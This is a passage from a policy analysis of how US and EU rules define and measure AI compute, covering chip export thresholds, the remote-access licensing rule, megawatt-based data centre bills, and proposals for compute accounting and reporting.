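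The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made this decision a rule in January. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now review applications case by case, rather than presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The limits again seem to be based on existing products. The MI325X, which the rule names alongside the H200, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's GB300, with a TPP of about 40,000 at 8 bits, is well over the TPP limit.

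The bureau wrote a definition of memory bandwidth that is hard to evade. It covers memory mounted beside the processor and memory elsewhere. If a maker leaves out any bandwidth, it must include that bandwidth in the figure for links. Applicants must also report link speed and memory capacity, but the rule sets no limit on either.

For these exports, an independent American laboratory must now test, in the United States, a sample from every shipment and confirm its specifications, because a data sheet is no longer enough. The exporter must also show that sales to China won't delay American orders. Each product's sales to China, measured in TPP, can be at most half of its sales in the United States. A company that had sold a million H200s to American customers could send China up to 500,000.

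Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that officials had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. If all had been H200s, they would have added more than 40% to the 2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's smuggling study implies China had at the end of 2025. But none had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. Some members of Congress want to permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

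### From the chip to the service

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there rented them to customers in China. ChinaTalk estimates that such rentals, which a rule based on shipments can miss, make up about a fifth of China's compute.

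Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has required suppliers to have a licence to send advanced chips or servers to certain data centres anywhere in the world. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the rule applies if the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the data centre provides or will provide access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to or for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of all the covered chips in a group.

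The rule does not define "remote access". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting it, without receiving the hardware, software or technology.

The threshold, an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000, is low compared with the size of modern clusters. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that about 750 H100s or H200s would reach it, and dividing the threshold by the H100's TPP gives 758. For GB300s, the number would be 300 or fewer. DeepSeek's V3 cluster had an aggregate TPP of about 32 million, or 2.7 times the threshold.

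The American threshold limits how much computing power customers can use at once, not the total number of operations they perform. A data centre would exceed it by renting Chinese customers 800 H100s for a day, but not by renting them 700 for a year. A customer with 758 H100s running at 40% utilisation would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations, the total at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

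The earlier American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was more permissive, but the government never enforced it and has now rescinded it. It would have let exporters send one recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year under an exception for small orders, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s.

### How can an export rule cover a chip that stays put?

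The new rule applies to data centres by treating a change in use as a transfer. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad may need a new authorisation if the operator starts using them to provide restricted access. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The operator would then need a US licence, even though the chips haven't moved.

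The rule also adds up the capacity of linked data centres that share resources or workloads, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by putting 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Thailand and running them as one system. This is a change from the definition of a supercomputer, which leaves out computers joined over long distances.

Indirect access also counts. Legal 500 gives the example of a data centre whose customer is outside the restricted countries but trains models for a Chinese company. Operators therefore have to know who their customers' customers are. If a data centre refuses to provide enough information, the exporter must normally assume the use is prohibited. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give operators the right to the information they need.

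Whether a licence is needed also depends on how the chips are used, which can't be determined from a data sheet. A data centre can exceed the threshold without a licence if the Chinese customer uses the chips only for a commercial recommender system, which ranks or suggests products or content, and the supplier reports the arrangement. The same chips would need a licence if the customer used them to generate text.

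It is less clear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately. WilmerHale describes a total for all the restricted companies that use a data centre, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to compute for "a" restricted company. If ten Chinese start-ups each rented 100 H100s from the same data centre, their combined 15.8 million TPP would exceed the threshold, although each would be well below it alone.

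The rule may also miss weaker chips. It counts chips on the same control list as the 2023 rule, and the H20 falls below the 2023 thresholds. So a foreign data centre could apparently rent out any number of H20s without reaching 12 million TPP, unless the bureau specified them in a separate notice.

Operators that already exceed the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Suppliers also need a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, whoever the customer is. Recipients with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports that include the TPP and quantity of the chips.

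The legal basis for controlling the service is uncertain. According to WilmerHale, the bureau used to advise that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology. The bureau had also supported a bill that would have given it this power, but Congress has not passed it.

According to National Law Review, the Bureau of Industry and Security now maintains that its rules have covered such rentals since 2023. The bureau's statements from that year cast doubt on part of that claim. When a commenter warned that Chinese users could rent computers abroad, the bureau replied that it shared the concern and was still considering how to respond. Its claim is stronger when a Chinese company is the main user of a data centre, because the 2023 rule did cover chips exported "for" such a company. In guidance from May 2026, the Bureau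 of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters that this requirement was still in force, whatever country the chips were going to.

### Is a data sheet a good basis for control?

Officials' main argument for data-sheet measures is that they give clear answers. Companies had complained that performance could be calculated in several ways under the 2022 rule. One commenter warned that only a small group of experts could understand that rule, and that other companies might stop legal sales to be safe. The bureau disagreed that the rule was that hard to understand, but in 2023 it simplified the tests and introduced TPP with what it called clear, objective criteria. An exporter and an official who read the same specifications should now get the same number.

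A fixed specification is also easier to enforce than a benchmark score, which rises as software improves. Under a benchmark threshold, a chip could leave the United States legally in January and be over the limit by July, even though its TPP had not changed.

Because TPP ignores software and memory, a chip with a higher TPP is not always more attractive to buyers. Published 16-bit rates for versions of Huawei's Ascend 910B imply a TPP of 4,480 to 6,400, about two to three times that of Nvidia's H20, yet Chinese companies bought billions of dollars' worth of H20s. The H20's fast memory and Nvidia's mature software probably explain much of this, as does the limited supply of Huawei's chips.

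When a threshold is published, companies can design chips to fall just below it. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,300, which is above the 4,800 threshold. Nvidia therefore made a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

But a control can still serve its purpose after a chip is redesigned to comply with it. It would take about 110,000 H20s to match the peak arithmetic throughput of the 16,384 H100s that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The 2023 rule made Nvidia's legal exports much worse for training. It did little to limit inference because its thresholds did not cover memory, and inference has since become a larger share of AI companies' computing needs.

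Chip companies tend to object to the controls more than to the formula. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and argued that they had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Among the comments that the Bureau of Industry and Security published in 2023, one warned that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones, and another that foreign companies would design American technology out of their products. Nvidia has an interest in selling more chips, but the argument is plausible, since a buyer who can't get an H100 has more reason to make an Ascend work. The argument is about whether to have a threshold, though, so a better measure of performance would not resolve it.

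Independent researchers have argued for controlling both chips and the services that rent them out. Sastry and colleagues make a case for controlling chips, but it is weakened because a company that suppliers refuse to sell chips to can still rent them. The new American threshold is a rate of computation. Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to track that rate as well as the total amount of computation.

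Enforcing the November rule will be harder than checking a data sheet, because officials need to know where the chips are, who is renting them and for what. Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips, according to Lau and colleagues. Malaysia plans to make its data centres disclose their GPU imports and electricity use, The Vanguard USA reports.

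## Why do data centre laws measure facilities by electrical power?

The US government once planned to track large AI facilities by their computing speed. President Biden's 2023 executive order required anyone who bought, built or owned a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by network links of more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical peak speed for training AI that reached 10^20 operations per second. Officials could replace these initial values.

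The location and network conditions ruled out scattered chips. The speed condition was imprecise because the order did not specify a number format. In mid-2024, xAI's 100,000 H100s had a combined peak of 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits, about 1% below the threshold. At 8 bits, their peak was twice as high, well above the threshold, so whether xAI had to report them depended on which format was used.

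After President Trump revoked the order, members of Congress who wrote data centre bills in 2026 mostly used megawatts instead, because they were addressing a different problem. The order was meant to show the government who could train powerful models, while most of the 2026 bills are about who pays for new power stations and lines. CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs* describes lawmakers under pressure over rising electricity prices, which many voters blame partly on AI.

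### What do the American bills cover?

Only one of the main bills, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, has become law. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *US Energy Bill Promises 'Cheaper, Cleaner Energy', Says Senator*. The House then passed it by 249 to 176, and President Trump signed it on 3 December, as Manney reports in *Trump Signed The Permitting Law, So Now Who Pays* (2026). The Act bars utilities from charging other customers for the extra cost of serving a large data centre, even if the data centre stops buying power before the utility has recovered its costs.

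Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) explains that the September draft of the Act had more than one definition of a data centre. Its rules on prices for using the transmission network applied to a "computational load site" of any size, defined as one or more buildings at a single location that mainly contain computing equipment and are on the main power grid. The protections for other customers applied to a "covered load" of at least 20 megawatts. An owner could reach that threshold at one site or across several, so three 8-megawatt data centres with the same owner would count. The draft excluded computers that merely support some other business, such as those in a factory's server room.

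Both terms listed AI as one use among several, including cloud computing and cryptocurrency mining, so a site could fall under either term without running any AI.

Congress changed parts of the draft before passing the Act. For example, it cut the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's (FERC) deadline for revising its policy on transmission prices from 270 days to 90. TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* reports that the 20-megawatt threshold was still in the version the Senate passed, but some of the finer wording may have changed.

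The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* is the only one of the three main bills that applies only to sites that run AI. It would require operators of "artificial intelligence data centers" to report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year. A site qualifies if its rated capacity or peak load is above 50 megawatts and it houses equipment for training, running or deploying AI at scale. AI does not have to be the site's main use, so a 60-megawatt cloud campus that devotes a sixth of its power to AI might have to report. A 45-megawatt site that only trains models would not have to report, because it is below the power threshold.

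The Ratepayer Protection Act has the highest threshold, at 100 megawatts on a single site or campus. The U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), the version of the bill that went before a House committee in July, covers customers who use electricity "primarily to operate information technology infrastructure" for data storage and computation. It mentions neither AI nor cryptocurrency, but a large enough cryptocurrency mine would qualify.

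| Text | Term | Size | Must the site run AI? | Does it cover cryptocurrency mines? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Affordability and Jobs Act (September draft) | Computational load site | No minimum | No | Yes, by name | Later version signed into law |
| American Affordability and Jobs Act (September draft) | Covered load | 20 MW or more | No | Yes, by name | Later version signed into law |
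| AI Environmental Impacts Act | AI data center | Above 50 MW | Yes | No, unless they also run AI | Introduced, not passed |
| Ratepayer Protection Act (committee version) | Large-load customer | 100 MW or more | No | Yes, by description | Passed the House, blocked in the Senate |

The Ratepayer Protection Act would only have required state regulators to consider making data centres pay. The House passed it by 417 to 3 on 16 September, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US Senate kills bill that could potentially shield Americans* reports that the bill got 57 votes in the Senate two weeks later, three fewer than it needed to advance. Opponents, mostly Democrats, called it toothless.

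Other bills set different thresholds. The U.S. House's *Protecting Ratepayers Act* would require data centres of 5 megawatts or more to use off-grid power and water. Representative Greg Landsman's No Harm Data Centers Act covers those above 50 megawatts, and he plans to fold it into one large data centre bill in the next Congress, according to *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when that Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

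### Why do legislators like megawatts?

Power is easy to measure. The utility already meters it, and one reading covers the whole site, whatever equipment is inside. To measure the site's computing speed, a regulator would need a list of its chips and would have to choose a number format for the measurement.

Legislators can also apply a power threshold before a facility is built. A developer has to tell the utility how much power it wants so that the utility can design the connection. The developer may not have chosen its chips by then, and will probably replace them several times over the life of the building. The September draft of the American Affordability and Jobs Act applied its threshold in advance, counting a project built in phases if its owner could reasonably expect it to reach 20 megawatts when complete. A similar rule in operations per second would require developers to predict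 the speed of chips that are not yet on sale.

The strongest reason is that megawatts measure the burden on the grid that the bills address. A substation that delivers 100 megawatts costs the same whether the chips it powers are fast or slow. A threshold in megawatts also keeps its meaning over time, since 20 megawatts will be the same load in 2036 as today, while 10^20 operations per second will probably be much less remarkable.

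Peak demand is an imperfect measure even for this purpose. A cryptocurrency mine that shuts down on hot evenings, when the grid is busiest, is easier to supply than a chatbot service that must run continuously. The September draft therefore offered a lower transmission price to customers who accept interruptions. Sites that generate their own power are another difficulty. A gigawatt data centre with gas turbines and no grid connection would not be a computational load site, but it would be an AI data center under the environmental bill, which counts the site's load wherever the electricity comes from.

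If the aim is to protect the grid, the reason for covering only data centres is not obvious. The Ratepayer Protection Act originally applied to any non-residential customer with a demand of 100 megawatts or more, which would have included factories, according to Broadband Breakfast. House committee leaders then narrowed it to data centres. E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill* reports that technology companies want the same treatment as other large power users, and that the change could prompt lawsuits.

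The companies' objection is reasonable, because a 100-megawatt smelter may need the same new substation as a data centre of that size. But Congress was responding to the growth of one industry. CBS News cites an International Energy Agency estimate that American data centres could more than double their electricity use between 2024 and the end of the decade. Some legislators also wanted to favour manufacturing. A part of the September draft titled "Protection of American Industry" would have let states charge data centres more than factories. The megawatt threshold in these bills reflects the burden on the grid, but limiting them to computing sites was a political choice about who should pay.

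### What does the EU want to triple?

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a draft regulation published on 3 June, aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in the next five to seven years and meet the EU's needs by 2035. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on the draft before it becomes law.

Article 2 contains 23 definitions, including "frontier AI", "AI agent" and "hardware", but none for computing capacity, data centre capacity or AI computing resources. It defines "data centre" by referring to an EU regulation on energy statistics.

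The missing definitions matter because later articles use the terms. Article 15 requires the Commission to monitor the "compute capacity available", the demand for "data centre capacity" and the gap between supply and demand, without giving a unit for any of them. If officials measured supply in operations per second and demand in megawatts, they could not subtract one from the other to find the gap.

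Article 9 has a similar problem. It would require the EU to at least match the AI computing resources that member states contribute to certain frontier AI projects, as far as its capacity allows. Suppose member states contributed a million hours on GB300s. If compute were measured in hours, the EU could match that with a million hours on H100s, but it would provide only about 40% as much 8-bit arithmetic.

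The tripling target appears in the explanatory memorandum and in the financial statement attached to the proposal, not in the article on monitoring. The financial statement gives a different deadline, 2030. Neither document gives a unit for the target. The best clue is the financial statement's list of indicators for tracking progress. The first is installed computing capacity in "MW IT load", and the second is general-purpose and AI-optimised compute, "measured also in FLOPs", which must mean a rate here.

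The proposal separates AI capacity from other computing in one indicator, but sets no target for that indicator. Read literally, the proposal would let the EU triple its data centre capacity by building only facilities for web hosting and storage.

Jones Day's *EU Data Center Rules Combine Expansion Incentives with New Energy Obligations* reports that European data centres are expected to grow from roughly 10 gigawatts of installed capacity to around 35 by 2030. If 10 gigawatts is the right baseline, tripling capacity would still leave the EU about 5 gigawatts short of that forecast.

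European and American megawatt figures are also not directly comparable. The European figures count IT load, which covers only the computing equipment, while the American bills count the demand of the whole site, including cooling. A data centre with an IT load of 18 megawatts that needs another 20% for cooling and other losses draws 21.6 megawatts. It would be below 20 megawatts in the European statistics but above the American threshold.

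### How much computing does a megawatt provide?

The answer depends on the chips. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, and a rack with 72 GB300s, which are about two generations newer, draws roughly 140. A megawatt therefore runs about 784 H100s or 514 GB300s, leaving out cooling for the building. Multiplying by each chip's published peak rates gives these totals:

| What one megawatt provides | H100 | GB300 | Change |
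|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 784 | 514 | Down by a third |
| 16-bit peak (FLOP/s) | 7.8 × 10^17 | 1.3 × 10^18 | 1.7 times |
| 8-bit peak (FLOP/s) | 1.6 × 10^18 | 2.6 × 10^18 | 1.7 times |
| Peak in the chip's fastest format (FLOP/s) | 1.6 × 10^18 | 7.7 × 10^18 | 5 times |
| 64-bit peak (FLOP/s) | 5.3 × 10^16 | 7 × 10^14 | Down by about 99% |
| Agent inference (one H100 = 1) | 784 | About 12,900 | 16 times |

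The fastest format is 8-bit on the H100 and 4-bit on the GB300. In the last row, one GB300 equals about 25 H100s, following Epoch AI's inference index. The 64-bit figure falls sharply because Nvidia left most of the 64-bit arithmetic circuits out of the GB300. A megawatt of GB300s is much better than a megawatt of H100s for running AI agents, moderately better for training models at 16 bits, and far worse for climate models.

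The gain in performance per megawatt also depends on which parts' power is counted. Counting only the chips' power, at 700 watts for an H100 and 1,400 for a GB300, lowers the gain at 8 bits from 1.7 times to about 1.3, because other parts, such as fans and ordinary processors, take a larger share of the power in the H100 server.

The 2023 order's cluster definition does not correspond to a fixed number of megawatts, because the power needed depends on the hardware and the numerical precision. At 16 bits, reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 129 megawatts of H100 servers or 78 megawatts of GB300 racks. At 8 bits, it takes about 64 megawatts of H100 servers or 39 megawatts of GB300 racks.

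As chips improve, facilities can also do more computing while staying below a fixed power threshold. With 20% added for cooling and other losses, the 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B would draw about 25 megawatts at full power, enough to be a covered load. About 6,500 GB300s have the same peak 8-bit performance but would draw only 15 megawatts. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s would need about 3 megawatts, below even the 5-megawatt threshold. These gaps would be a serious flaw in a law meant to find the developers of powerful models, though not in one about electricity bills.

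By the same arithmetic, a tripling in megawatts would be a poor measure of growth in the EU's AI capacity. If Europe's 10 gigawatts consisted entirely of H100 servers, which is far from true, adding 20 gigawatts of GB300s would increase its 8-bit capacity more than fourfold and its capacity to run agents more than thirtyfold. Replacing every H100 with GB300s instead would raise its 8-bit capacity by about two-thirds without adding any power.

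Power can also overstate AI compute. Bitcoin miners use chips that perform one fixed calculation and can't run a neural network, so a 20-megawatt Bitcoin mine is a covered load with no AI compute. An AI data centre may also have a 100-megawatt grid connection long before it has enough chips to use it.

The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act would supply some of the missing information by directing the EPA to write guidelines for reporting a site's electricity use and capacity, along with its "performance per watt". Anyone could then estimate a site's speed by multiplying its performance per watt by the watts its computers draw. The EPA would first have to choose a number format, because a GB300 performs six times as many operations per watt at 4 bits as at 16.

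## Could one standard definition serve every purpose?

Take a data centre with 20,000 H100s on one site. Its 2,500 servers draw up to 25.5 megawatts, and cooling and other losses raise the total to about 30. The chips have a combined 16-bit peak of 2.0 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If the owner trains one model on all of them for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the run takes about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The main definitions treat this facility very differently:

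| Definition | The facility's figure | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cluster rule of 2023 (revoked) | 2.0 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s | Below |
| American Affordability and Jobs Act (September draft) | 30 MW | 20 MW | Covered |
| AI Environmental Impacts Act (not passed) | 30 MW | Above 50 MW | Not covered |
| US export controls on chips | TPP of 15,832 per chip | 4,800 | Every chip covered |
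| US rule on remote access | 317 million TPP, if Chinese companies rent it all | 12 million | Licence needed |
| OECD cloud data, if the facility is private | Nothing | None | Omitted |
| OECD cloud data, if it is one public cloud zone | One zone | A top-tier chip | One Tier 1 zone |
| EU AI Act | 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Above |
| California SB 53 | 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | Below |

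Some of these results could easily change. The model would cross California's threshold if the run lasted 146 days, or 73 days if the developer trained at 8 bits and kept utilisation at 40%. Replacing the H100s with 8,000 GB300s would leave the site's peak 8-bit performance about the same but cut its power demand to about 19 megawatts, below the 20-megawatt threshold.

The power figure also depends on how it is estimated. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would put the facility at the 20-megawatt threshold. Counting only the 700 watts that each chip draws gives 14 megawatts. An official who knew the number of chips but not what else the power figure included could not tell whether the energy law applied.

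### The case for one standard

A common standard would make national statistics easier to compare. The OECD lets each country decide what counts as domestic, so if an American company built a data center in Norway and rented it to a German firm, all three countries could count its chips as domestic.

A single definition could also leave developers fewer gaps to exploit. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that narrow counting rules let a developer make a model look cheap. Its example is DeepSeek's V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the training of R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek used to help train V3. If every law counted such "teacher" models the same way, a developer would at least get the same total under EU and California law.

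Companies would also have less duplicate paperwork. The operator of the example facility might have to describe the same machines three times, giving their power demand to a utility, chip numbers to an American supplier and a training estimate to the European Commission.

Common definitions are most needed in agreements between states. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of where chips are, and five include reports on how owners use them. A limit in such an agreement could be a total in FLOP, a rate in FLOP/s or a TPP figure. If two governments agreed on a limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s per site without naming a number format, the example facility would comply if its performance were measured at 16 bits but not at 8 bits.

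Inspectors can't rely on finding every data centre themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts but might miss smaller ones. Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, has located the buildings that house just 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Under an agreement, inspectors would therefore learn about most existing capacity from governments' own declarations, which they can check only if both sides count capacity in the same way.

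### The case against

Even a single ministry may need more than one measure. The OECD distinguishes "scale-up" policy, which funds a few large systems for the hardest problems, from "scale-out" policy, which funds many small ones to widen access. Thailand and Indonesia have taken the scale-out approach, with small clusters in universities. If a government bought 20,000 chips, the national total would be the same whether it put them in one building or on 100 campuses. Only a second measure, such as the size of the largest cluster, would show which policy it had followed.

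Fixed thresholds also become obsolete as technology advances. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed 10^26. Regulators can raise a threshold, but it is harder to fix a unit that has stopped measuring the right thing. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* warns that if refinement after the main training run keeps producing more capability per operation, the total number of operations will become a worse guide to what a model can do. Any laws that used a common definition based on that total would all have this problem.

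A standard unit can favour one company's designs. If compute is measured in H100-equivalents based on 8-bit arithmetic, doubling a chip's arithmetic rate doubles its score, but doubling its memory adds nothing. Governments that set purchasing targets in that unit would steer money towards companies that prioritise arithmetic speed, even where memory limits most of the work. A unit based on inference would tend to favour companies that prioritise memory.

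Much of the most useful information is also secret. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) rates a company's breakdown of its compute by activity as highly sensitive, because it would show competitors how much compute the company has and how productive its research is. In 2024, many leading AI companies stopped disclosing how much compute they used for pre-training. A standard based on public figures would lack the best data, as the OECD's count of cloud zones does.

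Finally, a common standard could make loopholes worse. Erben and colleagues point out that every legal definition of training compute gives developers a reason to build models that comply with its wording but not its purpose. A trick that gets around one law's definition may fail against a different definition, but it would work against every law if they all shared the same one.

### Shared terms and separate measures

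Most of these objections apply to a single measure, not to a shared vocabulary. The glossary of *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) shows what one could look like. An AI chip sits on an accelerator, a circuit board that also holds memory. A server contains several accelerators, a cluster connects many servers, and a data centre houses one or more clusters. In these terms, the example facility has 20,000 AI chips on 20,000 accelerators in 2,500 servers, forming one cluster in one data centre. Many writers use "AI chip" and "accelerator" interchangeably. This doesn't affect the count for H100s, which have one chip per board, but counting boards as chips would halve the chip count if each board carried two.

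Governments could go further and agree on a standard record of facts about each facility, from which each agency would calculate its own measure:

| Purpose | Facts needed from the record |
|---|---|
| National statistics | Chip models and numbers, location, owner, main users |
| Export controls | Peak rate in each number format, memory speed, who rents the chips |
| Energy law | Maximum power demand, and whether it includes cooling |
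| Model regulation | Chips used, running time, number format, utilisation |

Company accounts already work this way. Tax officials, lenders and shareholders calculate different figures from them, and don't expect profit to equal cash.

The record could show that a cluster performed 6.2 × 10^25 operations, but people could still dispute which of them the law should count as training. A complete record would also be valuable to spies and competitors, so governments would have to protect it.

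*Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, a forum post, suggests creating an international measurement body similar to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures. It would start with readings from the counters already built into GPUs, which users could share with little or no effort. Engineers can use such readings to catch mistakes, as when Nvidia's engineers found that one training job had reported twice its real utilisation. But engineers already mostly agree on what a FLOP is. The main disagreement is over which FLOPs to include, and a measurement body would do little to resolve it.

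### Which operations should an account include?

Heim and colleagues introduced the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much compute a customer has used on a cluster. Accounting for a particular model's compute also requires rules about what to include, and the main proposals differ on those rules.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include leading AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* counting every operation equally, whatever its precision, and accepting approximations that change the total by less than 5%. It would exclude model versions that the developer discards, as well as recomputation, in which chips repeat calculations because storing the earlier results would take too much memory.

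Recomputing every prediction step raises training from about six operations per weight for each token to about eight. A run in which the chips performed 1.2 × 10^26 operations would then count as 9 × 10^25 under the industry rule, below a threshold of 10^26.

Casper and colleagues would include both recomputation and discarded versions. They would count everything the developer spent on the way to the final system, including data preparation and the training of teacher models, and they propose three main safeguards and exemptions:

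- Developers could leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, if they can justify this to an auditor.
- They could leave out the compute behind free, openly available resources, except perhaps those they had released themselves in the previous six months or so.
- Cost and compute would each have a separate threshold, because a developer can replace machine-written data, which takes a lot of compute, with human-written data, which takes a lot of money.

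The exception for a developer's own recent releases is a good idea, because it would close the apparent gap in the EU's guidelines for synthetic data that a developer publishes.

The industry rule on discarded versions is easier to apply, because a developer only has to trace the history of one finished model, but it leaves out most research and development compute. *Accounting for AI Inference in Corporate GHG Inventories* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimates that final training runs made up 9.6% of that compute at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax.

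If the owner of the example facility had OpenAI's ratio, a final run of 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP would imply about 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP of total research and development, more than six times California's threshold. Casper and colleagues would count less than that, because some of the research would belong to other models or to none in particular, though they accept that such grey areas are inevitable. Attributing even a tenth of the other research to this model would bring its total to about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is still above the threshold.

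Erben and colleagues build on the industry rules. They would also exclude discarded branches but would include work that depends on the current state of the model, such as the attempts it generates during reinforcement learning. When the hardware estimate and the model-based estimate differ, they suggest taking the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower figure. Estimates of 4 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP would give 4.8 × 10^25.

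On this point, the proposals by Casper and colleagues would be fairer to the public, though the industry rules would be fairer to the people who do developers' accounting. A regulator could reduce the conflict by asking for an itemised account, with separate lines for the final run, recomputation, synthetic data, teacher models and discarded versions. Regulators could then add up the lines relevant to each law. Casper and colleagues propose itemised reports in which the developer would describe each activity, explain its estimates and exemptions, and show the calculation. They acknowledge that this would add to companies' paperwork and could expose sensitive information.

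### Who would report what?

The duties already in force cover only parts of such a record. Developers have to notify the European Commission about models above 10^25 FLOP. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), the California and New York laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, review it every year and publish any material changes within 30 days. These frameworks describe how a company manages risk rather than listing its chips.

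*Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold laws and found that all of them impose duties based on training compute and none based on inference compute. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice is a partial exception. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that the code requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them again after certain changes in inference compute, and to update their reports if more inference makes a model materially more capable. But these rules apply only to models that are already covered.

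Cloud companies could supply much of the missing information from their billing and monitoring records. Some record how busy each chip is, though they generally can't see a customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues want them to keep records on large domestic customers as well as foreign ones, and to check whether developers' reports are plausible. In early 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those that trained very large models.

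*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry in which chip owners or data centre operators would tell a central regulator what chips they have and where, and update the entry after each sale. A second registry would list data centres that use more than about 1 megawatt, roughly enough to power 1,000 H100s, even if they had no AI chips yet. The paper rates both as highly feasible within a year, which seems optimistic for the second because it would cover thousands or tens of thousands of sites.

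| Who reports | What | To whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Models above 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | In force |
| Suppliers of some exempt foreign data centres | TPP and number of chips, monthly | US Commerce Department | In force |
| Owners of large clusters | Location and computing power | US government | Revoked in 2025 |
| Cloud companies | Foreign customers that train very large models | US Commerce Department | Proposed in 2024 |
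| AI data centre operators | Electricity use and performance per watt | US Environmental Protection Agency | Bill not passed |
| Model developers | Itemised compute and cost | Regulators | Proposed by Casper and colleagues |
| AI companies | Compute by activity | Governments, in confidence | Proposed by Chan and colleagues |
| Chip owners or data centre operators | Number and location of chips | A central regulator | Proposed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* |

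To get around commercial secrecy, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report to the government in confidence, and that the public might see only totals for the whole industry. The categories would include pre-training, later training, evaluation, experiments, internal use of AI and service to customers. This would work better with many companies than with a few, because if only three reported, each could subtract its own figure and learn the combined total of the other two. Companies might also sort the same work into different categories, so the totals would still need common definitions.

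Checking reported compute is a separate problem from defining it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no existing regime had an independent technical way to confirm a reported training total. The American laboratory tests for chips bound for China confirm a chip's capabilities but don't show how anyone used it. Heim and colleagues hope that secure areas built into modern chips will eventually let a developer prove how much compute a job used without revealing its code or data, but researchers have done little work on this for training.

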